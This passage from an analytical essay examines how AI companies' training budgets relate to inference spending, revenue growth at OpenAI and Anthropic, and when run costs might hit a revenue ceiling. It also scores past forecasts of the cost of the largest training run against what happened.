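The company in the model is also a monopoly, so it never loses customers to a better product and sets its prices without competitors to consider. Competition could lower the best budget by driving prices down, or raise it by making it dangerous to fall behind. Hao and Merrill leave the effect of competition for later work.

Hao and Merrill also exclude values of γ below −1, at which each improvement in quality would attract more demand than the last, and the possibility that AI models speed up AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for something like the first case in 2025, when he wrote that the value of greater intelligence grows faster than exponentially and that he therefore saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill note that Altman has a clear interest in this claim and that it is poorly defined.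 But the $2 trillion gain in the earlier example would have to come from one of these excluded cases, so their results do not apply to it.

### How training budgets follow sales

A developer can often reach the same performance either by training more or by using more compute for each answer. For example, a smaller model might work through a problem in steps, or produce many answers from which a checker picks the best. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* examined several such techniques in 2023. As a rule of thumb, each could reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 if the other increased by somewhat more than a factor of 10.

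Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes the simplifying assumption that using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth. Total compute is then lowest when it is split equally between the two. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If it used 10 for training instead, it would need only 10 for inference, and its total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 without customers noticing a difference. Increasing training tenfold again, to 100, would cut inference to 1 and bring the total back up to 101.

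Training and inference should get similar amounts of compute even if the tradeoff between them is not exactly one-for-one. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 10^k, training should get k/(1 + k) of the total. At k = 2, that is two thirds. One use would need more than ten times as much compute as the other only if k were below 0.1 or above 10, and the techniques in the 2023 study are far from both limits.

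This balance links training to sales, because the amount of inference depends on how much customers use the model. If usage doubled in the example with 10 zettaFLOP for each purpose, the company would need 10 for training and 20 for inference with the same model. Retraining and using 14.1 for each would save 1.7 zettaFLOP. Doubling usage therefore justifies about 41% more training compute at the same level of performance. The company might use even more if a better model would also bring in new customers.

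Company budgets fit the rule fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, a little over half of its reported spending on compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least two and a half times as much on training, research and internal use as on serving customers. At both companies, the two kinds of spending are well within a factor of ten of each other. The fit is looser if only final runs count as training. In 2024, OpenAI's final runs cost only a fifth of the $2.4 billion it spent on inference and hosting.

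Inference is not quite the same as sales, though. Nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to serving free ChatGPT users. A company can also increase revenue by raising prices without using more compute, and under this argument it would then have no reason to train more.

A company may be able to trade training compute for inference compute only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives newer evidence from a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many inference tokens to match the scores of models trained with ten times the compute. Beyond certain budgets, however, extra compute of one kind hardly made up for a shortage of the other. A company that has already done everything it can to save on inference might therefore still spend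 most of its compute on inference.

Fast growth can also make a training budget look excessive next to current sales, because a growing company sets the budget by the sales it expects. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* considers a company with a 50% gross margin that uses half of its compute to serve customers. The profit on that half pays for the other half, which the company uses for research and training, so it breaks even. Suppose it needs three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year. If it has 100 units of compute now, it will have 300 next year and use 150 of them for customers. It would therefore need 150 units for research this year, which is 50 more than it has in total.

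Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar balance on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, using made-up round numbers. In his example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training. The company earns a $50 billion profit, and training costs a third of its revenue.

Amodei argues against spending more on training because returns diminish. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion buys only 1.4 times as much compute, which makes the model slightly better. Spending that extra $20 billion on inference instead would support another $60 billion of sales, if there were enough demand. But a company that put everything into training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money for next year's compute. Amodei thinks the split between training and inference will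 settle somewhere between the extremes, and uses 50% only as an illustration.

### What a rational company would spend on transformative AI

None of these calculations covers a model that would change the whole economy. In the discussion under her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to estimate what such a model would be worth to a company. Her 2020 forecast capped spending at 1% of GDP, and a commenter had questioned the use of one country's GDP, since multinational companies depend on the world economy. Cotra replied that she had tried using world output but had then wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination is weaker across the world than within a country. National GDP also offered more historical cases for comparison.

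She thought a forecaster could project in more detail what a single company would pay. The projection would need the economic gain to the world from a transformative model, the share of that gain its developer could keep as profit, and the size of the leading company over time. From these, the forecaster could estimate how much a rational company should be willing to invest.

The $2 trillion in the earlier example could come from such a calculation. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts world output at $111 trillion a year. If a transformative model added 10% to that and its developer kept 2% of the addition, the developer would earn about $220 billion a year, or $2 trillion over nine years. A 5% chance of earning that is worth $100 billion before discounting. The 10%, the 2%, the nine years and the 5% are all guesses, and halving any one of them halves the result. None of them depends on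 the company's present sales, but the company's size still matters because it affects how much the company can finance.

The commenter thought that spending might well be "irrational" by this standard. For example, Microsoft's profits made one of its owners rich, and he put much of the money into global development, which did not improve Microsoft's own results. If the money for a transformative model came from a budget for altruism or exploration, a company might spend more than the expected profit justified.

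An exploratory $1 billion run that loses money can still be a rational investment if it shows whether a $50 billion run would work. The formula can include this by counting the value of that information as part of the run's return. Altruistic spending is harder to include because the funder wants something other than profit.

Cotra agreed that spending could differ from the rational amount but thought companies were more likely to spend too little. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, and a company might lack the capital to invest as much as the potential profit justified.

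OpenAI and Anthropic each hold far more cash than their largest training run costs, which is evidence against the idea that a shortage of capital limits spending on a single run. A shortage matters more for the total they can commit to data centres.

Amodei gave another reason to expect underspending. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and he calculated that if that continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. But the company has to order its compute a year or two in advance. He said that if it committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, and that a forecast wrong by a single year would be enough to cause this. He therefore planned for less growth than he thought possible and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

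The value formula leaves out this danger because it averages over success and failure. A 5% chance of $2 trillion is worth $100 billion on average, but a company that spends $100 billion on it has a 95% chance of losing all of it. An investor with shares in many companies might accept that bet, but the company gets only one try and may not survive losing a year's revenue. I think this risk is a better reason than the shortage of capital to expect companies to spend less than the expected gain, particularly when most of that gain comes from a small chance of a very large payoff.

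### Rivals and cheap imitation

Cotra's second input, the share of the gain that a developer keeps, depends mostly on its competitors. They can force prices down, which lowers the margin, and they can shorten a model's useful life. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to equipment that wears out very quickly, and say that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

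Competition can raise training budgets even when total sales don't grow, because a company that doesn't train may lose customers to a rival that does. Suppose two companies each have $100 billion of annual revenue, and if only one trains a new model, the other will lose half its sales to it for three years. At a 30% margin, each would pay up to $45 billion to avoid that loss. If both train, neither loses customers. Each made a reasonable decision, but together they may have spent $90 billion without earning any extra revenue to pay for it.

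A company's profit depends partly on how many competitors it has. Amodei expects AI to resemble cloud computing, in which high costs of entry leave three or four large suppliers with moderate profits. He also thinks that AI models differ more than cloud services do, which makes it harder for customers to switch. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that new AI techniques spread unusually fast and that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives are. On that view, a company keeps its profit only while it stays ahead, so it can never stop paying for new runs. Amodei conceded that if AI models learned to build other models, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy.

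Imitators can narrow the leader's advantage without matching its budget. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares a leading developer, whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone who spends a constant $1,000 on training. The gap in prediction error widens at first, then narrows, because successive increases in compute improve the leader's model less and less, while better chips and algorithms help both. This suggests that the leader will find it harder to stay ahead simply by spending more. Customers with difficult work may still pay more for the best model, though, because even a small gap in prediction error could matter a great deal to them.

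Falling prices similarly reduce the value of a run. According to Altman, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. In the first example, new sales of $20 billion a year for two years at a 50% margin were worth $20 billion. If the price of that level of AI fell tenfold after the first year and customers used no more of it, second-year sales would be $2 billion. The two years would be worth $11 billion, provided that the cost of serving customers fell just as fast. Lower prices usually increase use, which would recover some of the loss.

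A larger run also takes time, during which rivals can release their own models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* names market pressure as a likely reason OpenAI did not train GPT-5 for longer. GPT-5 spent only four months as OpenAI's leading model. If rivals had kept to the same schedule, a two-month delay could have halved that time and reduced gross profit by about $1 billion.

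## When company revenue grows as fast as training costs

The time-to-ceiling formula sets a rising cost against a fixed ceiling. Revenue rises too, and at the leading AI developers it has been rising faster than the cost of training runs. If the cost of a run grows at g orders of magnitude a year and revenue at h, the gap between them shrinks by only g − h a year, so

years to the ceiling = log₁₀(L / C) / (g − h)

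where C and L are today's cost and today's revenue. If h equals g, the gap never changes. If h is larger, the gap widens and the cost never reaches the ceiling.

The table uses a $1 billion training run, $100 billion of revenue and costs that grow by a factor of 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year.

| Revenue each year | h | Years until a run costs a year's revenue | Revenue by then |
|---|---|---|---|
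| Falls 20% | −0.10 | 4.0 | $41 billion |
| Stays flat | 0 | 5.0 | $100 billion |
| Grows 26% | 0.10 | 6.7 | $470 billion |
| Grows 50% | 0.18 | 8.9 | $3.7 trillion |
| Doubles | 0.30 | 20 | more than world output |
| Triples | 0.48 | never | – |

The last two rows are not usable forecasts. A company whose revenue started at $100 billion and doubled every year would, within about ten years, take in as much as the whole world produces in a year, about $111 trillion. Its growth has to slow before then, and the date of the crossing depends mostly on when it slows.

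For a fast-growing company, it makes more sense to assume a fast phase followed by a slow one. Suppose revenue triples each year for two years and then grows 26% a year. The gap between revenue and training cost widens from 2 orders of magnitude to 2.15 during the fast phase, and the two cross after 9.2 years instead of 6.7. Each extra year of tripling delays the crossing by about a year and a quarter.

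### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

| Year | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.03 (reported) | – |
| 2023 | about 1 (reported) | 0.04 (company-stated) |
| 2024 | 3.7 (reported) | 0.39 (company-stated) |
| 2025 | 13.1 (reported) | 4.59 (company-stated) |
| 2026 | 35 (projected, full year) | 33.24 (company-stated, January to September) |

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6 times a year and Anthropic's more than tenfold. Both rates are well above the growth in training costs, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at 2.4 times a year. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported in Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and by Financial Express. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its column relies on press reports and, for 2026, on unnamed people familiar with its finances.

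Anthropic's growth has since slowed. According to Sacra, an investment research site, its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.6 in a year. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it did not expect comparable growth to continue, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

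Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) removes that effect by adding the two companies' revenue run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5 times |

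These are mostly reported figures, and the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic books the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its share. There are also signs of a slowdown within 2026, according to You and Bye, since the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

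Mature technology companies have recently grown by 20% to 30% a year, according to You and Bye. How soon the cost of a run would reach a company's revenue depends heavily on which company pays for it. Alphabet takes in about $510 billion a year. If that grows 26% a year and a run costs $1 billion today, the cost would catch up with Alphabet's revenue in nine years, compared with just under seven if the revenue stayed flat. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its present rate, the cost would never catch up.

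Anthropic's total computing costs have been shrinking relative to its revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, the company spent about $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 57 cents, because computing costs had risen 329% and revenue about 1,200%. OpenAI's compute spending, by contrast, is growing 3 times a year by Epoch AI's estimate, slightly faster than its revenue, which should grow 2.7 times in 2026. These spending figures cover all computing, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a single training run.

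### OpenAI's projection and the fastest-growing companies

In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue for the year. It projected that revenue would grow 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028, reaching about $100 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for precedents among US companies over the past fifty years, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers.

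Growing revenue from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years was rare, but Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google had done it. No company had gone from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Among US companies, Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years, followed by Nvidia, Apple and Amazon at eight, Walmart at nine and Google at ten. The median growth rate of these seven companies over the period was 1.3 times a year. Outside the United States, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five years.

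Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI would probably miss its target, but noted some weaknesses in the comparison. The thresholds are arbitrary. Nvidia took eight years, but most of its growth came in two years near the end, when its revenue more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI also relied heavily on asking AI models for examples and checked only some of the answers by hand, so it may have missed cases.

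Only two other companies with more than $10 billion of revenue were found to have doubled it in a year. Gilead Sciences did so in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere did in 2022 when gas prices jumped. Revenue at both levelled off and then fell over the next two years. This matters as much for a spending ceiling as the record growth rates do, because a company that orders computers when its revenue peaks still has to pay for them afterwards.

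So far OpenAI is ahead of its projection. At the historical median growth of 1.3 times a year, its revenue would have risen from $13 billion to $17 billion in 2026. OpenAI's projection implied $30 billion, and the people familiar with its finances expect $35 billion. To reach $100 billion in 2028, it now needs to grow about 1.7 times a year, which is still above the median but no longer unprecedented.

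If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, eleven times its 2025 revenue. Adding OpenAI's expected $35 billion gives $85 billion, which, according to The Information, is what the two companies had once "optimistically projected" for their combined revenue in 2027.

Simple extrapolation worked well over this period. Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026 if each company kept growing as it had since reaching a $1 billion run rate, about 10 times a year for Anthropic and 3.4 times for OpenAI. It called this method aggressive, since such growth often slows, and noted that both companies expected slower growth than the trends implied. Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*,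 though the difference in accounting helped. One correct forecast over a few months is weak evidence that the same trends will hold until 2030.

### The revenue assumption in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast within three years. Its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects the finances of the leading AI company from 2025 onwards.

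| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute cost | 1.8 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |

From 2025, revenue grows slightly more than threefold a year and compute costs grow 2.5-fold, so the ceiling rises faster than the cost. Dean also expects training runs to take a shrinking share of the company's compute, from 36% for the run that starts in 2026 to 20% by the end of 2027. If those shares apply to the whole compute bill, training costs about a third of revenue in 2026 and about a seventh in 2027.

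The revenue trend starts from two numbers, OpenAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024. Two points give one growth rate but can't show whether it is steady, and Dean's assumption of a gradual slowdown was a judgement. As some further support, he cited FutureSearch, a forecasting group, which found that the fastest companies had been taking less and less time to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. Doing so in four years would be a record, but in line with that trend.

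This support is limited because it counts only companies that reached $100 billion in revenue. Of the four companies that Epoch AI found to have grown fastest from $1 billion to $10 billion, only Google has reached $100 billion, and the other three have yet to pass $40 billion. When OpenAI was at $4 billion, it could have followed either path.

The projections for 2025 and 2026 were nevertheless close. But the company likely to exceed $45 billion in 2026 is Anthropic, which had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and was not part of the trend. Revenue at the leading AI company, whichever company that is, is easier to forecast than revenue at any one company, because a rival's growth can make up for a shortfall at OpenAI. A forecast of what OpenAI can spend is less reliable because it depends on OpenAI's revenue alone.

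Dean attributes the continued growth to AI agents that can work like remote employees, which would attract subscribers who pay high prices. He says this part of the forecast depends much more on the scenario's rapid progress than his estimates of chip production do. The revenue forecast is therefore partly a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### Forecasting the ceiling means forecasting AI

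Better models bring in more revenue, revenue pays for larger training runs, and larger runs produce better models. A simple model shows how much depends on the first of these links. It uses effective compute, which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra computation. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies revenue by 10^ε, and that the company always spends the same share of its revenue on training. Training spending then grows at the same rate as revenue, h. Hardware adds 0.14 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms, at 3 times a year, add 0.48. So

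h = ε × (h + 0.62), which gives h = 0.62 × ε / (1 − ε)

| ε | Effect on revenue of ten times the effective compute | Growth of revenue and training spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times a year |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 1.8 times a year |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2.6 times a year |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4.2 times a year |

The values of ε are illustrative, and the model leaves out competition, outside capital and the time customers take to adopt a product. Still, a modest change in how much customers value better AI models makes the difference between a mature company's growth and a start-up's.

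A forecaster who assumes that revenue will triple every year is also assuming that models will keep improving and that customers will keep paying for the improvement. Using the resulting high ceiling as evidence that AI will progress quickly would be circular. Forecasters can still use the ceiling to check a forecast for inconsistencies, such as a predicted training run that would cost more than the predicted revenue could support.

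Anthropic's accounts also show why revenue cannot outgrow spending indefinitely. Its revenue grew thirteenfold in a year because it spent 4.3 times as much on computing and earned about three times as much revenue per dollar of that spending. A company can raise revenue per dollar by charging more, serving customers more efficiently or giving them a larger share of its computers, but none of these can triple every year for long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell, as computing costs rose to about 58% of revenue from 55% in the first half. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed that quarter's operating loss mainly on short-term contracts for computing capacity, which cost considerably more than its long-term deals.

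You and Bye ask how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from the spread of existing models to more customers and uses. That spread slows after a few years, whereas better models can open new markets. They suggest that coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, as ChatGPT did in 2022, and that growth could slow again unless AI crosses another such threshold. OpenAI's run rate reached $1 billion in 2023 because of ChatGPT, and its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

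### How the loop can run in reverse

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* follows the same loop in the other direction, starting from the computers used to train the largest models. GPT-4 used about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. This would increase computing speed about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

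The Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion upfront. At the same rate of growth, a system in 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and one in 2030 would cost $770 billion. He thought the 2030 system would require commercial success. Without that success, spending would stop growing, and computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would have risen about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold rise at the slower rate would take 22 years, which gives his date of 2050.

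Each dollar of training might also buy less improvement by then. A model trained on the 2028 system could need 1,400 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of its compute. Nesov thought developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens fourteen times, which would probably work poorly. It was also unclear whether training models to reason would produce new abilities or only draw out ones they already had. In the simple model above, both problems would lower ε, so revenue would grow more slowly at a time when developers needed it to grow faster.

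Replies to the post mostly dispute the size of the slowdown. One commenter expects AI chip production to keep growing 1.3 times a year and chips to improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year rather than 1.4. The second 2,000-fold rise would then take about 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter thinks most of Nvidia's profit margin may disappear by 2030, which would make data centres that use its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov put the possible saving at 60% at most, which would bring the date forward by less than three years. The commenter who raised Nvidia's margin also expects AI progress to lag behind compute, so a slowdown in spending by 2029 would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

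Revenue growth has since made the 2028 system look affordable. Anthropic's run rate, about $80 billion in October 2026, would have to grow by 75% to reach $140 billion. For a year's revenue to cover the $770 billion system in 2030, the run rate would have to grow by about 76% a year for four years. That rate is far below Anthropic's recent growth but roughly three times that of a mature technology company. The argument still holds, but the slowdown now depends on whether growth falls below that rate before 2030.

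### Revenue as a sign of capability

Forecasters can also use revenue as evidence of how capable AI has become. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added revenue to its model of AI timelines in August 2026. The model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

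The group estimates that date in three ways, by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up AI gives software engineers, and the leading developer's revenue. For the revenue method, it fits a curve to past revenue and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The group then guesses what the leading developer's revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives, and calculates when revenue will reach that level.

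How long the company takes to reach the target depends heavily on both the target and the growth rate. Suppose a company has a revenue run rate of $80 billion and the Automated Coder arrives when that reaches $1 trillion. If revenue grows 6 times a year, within the group's assumed range of 5 to 7, the company gets there in 1.4 years. If it grows 3 times a year, the company takes 2.3 years. With a target of $300 billion, growth of 6 times a year gets it there in about nine months.

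The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, and it gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up engineers. A reader of the AI Futures Project update objected that competition can hold revenue down while models improve. For example, Nolan reports that lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Conversely, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while as adoption spreads, even if models stop improving.

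Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for every method. According to a footnote to the update, they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

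### Counting the same growth twice

Revenue figures can legitimately affect a forecast in two ways. High sales help pay for future training runs, and they suggest that current models are useful. But if a forecaster makes a separate forecast from each of these effects, their agreement doesn't confirm either one, because both use the same revenue figures.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Revenue then triples, which the forecaster considers three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The forecaster then notices that the extra revenue raises the spending ceiling, which also suggests an early date, and triples the odds again to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If the first factor of three already allowed for larger training runs, the second update counts the same revenue growth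 twice, and the probability should have stayed at 75%.

The same thing can happen less visibly in a large model. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters notes that the input data for their model date from December 2025 and that he now expects more AI capital expenditure than he did then. If he raised the model's compute inputs because AI companies were selling more, and raised its revenue growth rate for the same reason, one piece of news would bring the forecast date forward twice. He could avoid this by having the model calculate revenue growth from the new compute inputs. Alternatively, he could use revenue only to estimate how much companies can spend, and judge capability from test results or measurements of how much faster engineers work.

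## How past spending forecasts compare with what happened

In 2018, Carey thought a private company could spend at most $20 billion on computing for one experiment. No known training run has reached that amount in the eight years since, but his figure was about two hundred times too high as a guide to what companies would spend within five years.

### Carey's trend and the runs of 2022

At Carey's growth rates, the cost of the largest experiment would have reached $20 billion between spring 2022 and early 2023, a 2,000-fold rise from AlphaGo Zero. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, is a fair comparison. Each row of the table applies one cost measure to both models.

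| Measure | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised, chips only | $1.5 million | about $18 million | 12-fold |
| Final run at rental prices | $35 million | about $80 million | 2.3-fold |
| Final run and experiments | $10 million | $90 million | 9-fold |
| Purchase of the hardware | $35 million | $800 million | 23-fold |

The third row is closest to what Carey measured. The first two GPT-4 figures are rough conversions from the model's amortised cost of $40 million. They use the average chip share and the average gap between rental and amortised costs that Cottier and colleagues found. The largest rise in the table is about a ninetieth of what the trend required.

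At the end of 2022, when GPT-4 was still secret, the most expensive published system in Ben Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI was Google's language model Minerva, at $3.27 million. That was about twice his figure for AlphaGo Zero, which was nearly five years older. Estimates based on rental prices are higher but show no more growth. For PaLM, the model on which Google built Minerva, they range from $9.2 million to $23.1 million, less than the $35 million for AlphaGo Zero.

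The growth in compute that Carey's dates assumed had nearly stopped by the time he published. alexlyzhov (2021) added the largest experiments of the next three years to OpenAI's chart in a post on the forum LessWrong, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The compute used in the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

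One commenter objected that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had kept the trend roughly on track. An earlier estimate put its training at 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, assuming that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs. alexlyzhov replied that the 14 days probably covered all the agents together. DeepMind's later paper described 12 agents, each training for 44 days on 32 TPUs. He calculated that this took 2×10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. Another reader later found that alexlyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and lowered the figure to 6×10²² FLOP. Both figures are too low for AlphaStar to have kept the trend on track.

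Two explanations came up in the discussion. Disruptions in the chip market might have held back large runs for a while, or developers might have lacked a reason to pay for them, since research money is limited and a bigger model has to be useful for making money or answering a question. Neither explanation involves companies reaching the limit of their revenue.

Part of the stall also comes from Carey's choice to extrapolate from AlphaGo Zero, the most extreme point on the chart. It cost about 5,000 times as much as Cottier's trendline gives for a notable system of its date, whereas PaLM cost about 50 times as much as the trendline gives for its date. AlphaGo Zero's cost record lasted around four years, and no earlier record had lasted much more than two. Cottier's 2023 study found that costs grew by 0.44 orders of magnitude a year for all notable systems since September 2015, but by 0.58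 if the data begin just after AlphaGo Zero.

Growth then resumed with GPT-4, which used about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. That was most of the way to the run alexlyzhov had described, though at least a year late. He had expected such a run to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. GPT-4 cost about $80 million at rental prices. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) quotes Sam Altman as saying it cost "more than" $100 million.

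Carey called his figures upper bounds, so none of this refutes him, but a bound can hold and still be a poor forecast. A ceiling of $1 trillion or Alphabet's revenue would also have held. Costs stalled at less than a thousandth of Carey's limit, so the distance to the limit did not help predict when growth would slow. Anyone who read his crossing dates as the dates when spending would flatten would have expected the slowdown about four years too late, and would then have missed the recovery.

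### Forecasts for 2025

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the best-documented run for scoring the next group of forecasts. It cost about $400 million at rental prices, or roughly $200 million on an amortised basis, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that a forecast was wrong if it missed by only a factor of two.

Cotra assumed in 2020 that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar compared the participants' answers with Cotra's assumptions. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Dario Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might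 be a $10 billion model by 2025.

| Forecast | Made in | Cost of the largest run | Multiple of GPT-4.5's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET trendline, start of 2025 | 2022 | about $700 billion | 1,750–3,500 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 2023 | $10 billion | 25–50 |
| Cotra, 2025 | 2020 | $1 billion | 2.5–5 |
| Cottier's judgement, start of 2025 | 2023 | $380 million | 1–2 |
| Cottier's simple extrapolation, start of 2025 | 2023 | $60 million | 0.15–0.3 |
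| Superforecasters' median, end of 2024 | 2022 | $35 million | 0.09–0.18 |

The lower multiple in each row uses the rental price, and the higher one uses the amortised cost. The CSET row only extends the trendline, which Lohn and Musser did not expect to last that long.

Cottier's judgement was the most accurate, and his 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion easily contains the result. Cotra's forecast was too high by at most a factor of five, which is respectable for five years ahead. The superforecasters were looking only about two years ahead but missed by more, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million.

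How badly the superforecasters did depends on which models count. OpenAI paid for most of GPT-4.5's training in 2024 but released the model in 2025. If only models released by the end of 2024 count, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million looks much more accurate, because GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million. However, Hadshar had already judged the tournament's forecasts inaccurate in 2023, and found this striking because the forecasters had more recent information than Cotra and were forecasting for an earlier date.

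The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts were more clearly too low. Their medians imply that the cost of the largest run would double only every 8.4 years after 2024, reaching about $300 million in 2050. By the rental measure, OpenAI passed that amount within three years of the tournament. Cotra's two-year doubling time was also too long for the mid-2020s, but much closer.

The same forecasters underestimated other kinds of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the tournament's questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI ability an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their combined median did no better.

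That seems to support extrapolation, the method that failed badly for Carey and CSET. The results probably differ because the forecasters were predicting different kinds of quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of its questions concerned quantities that change slowly. A quantity that doubles every three and a half months can't stay on trend for long, and a small error in its growth rate produces a large error in the forecast within a few years.

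The accuracy of Amodei's forecasts depends on how cost is measured. His $10 billion forecast was at least 25 times too high for the computing used in a single run in early 2025. But it was about right if he meant the upfront cost of hardware, since the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. Cottier and colleagues report that he said in 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. GPT-4.5's computing cost less than half of that at rental prices, while its cluster probably cost $2 billion to $5 billion to buy.

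### Two dates for a $233 billion run

Cottier also forecast when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. His simple extrapolation began with Minerva in mid-2022 and used the growth rate of all 124 systems in his data, 0.49 orders of magnitude a year. It reached $233 billion in 2032, with a 90% interval of 2031 to 2036. His own judgement was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062. He reached that date by assuming a cost of $380 million at the start of 2025 and growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 1.6 times) a year.

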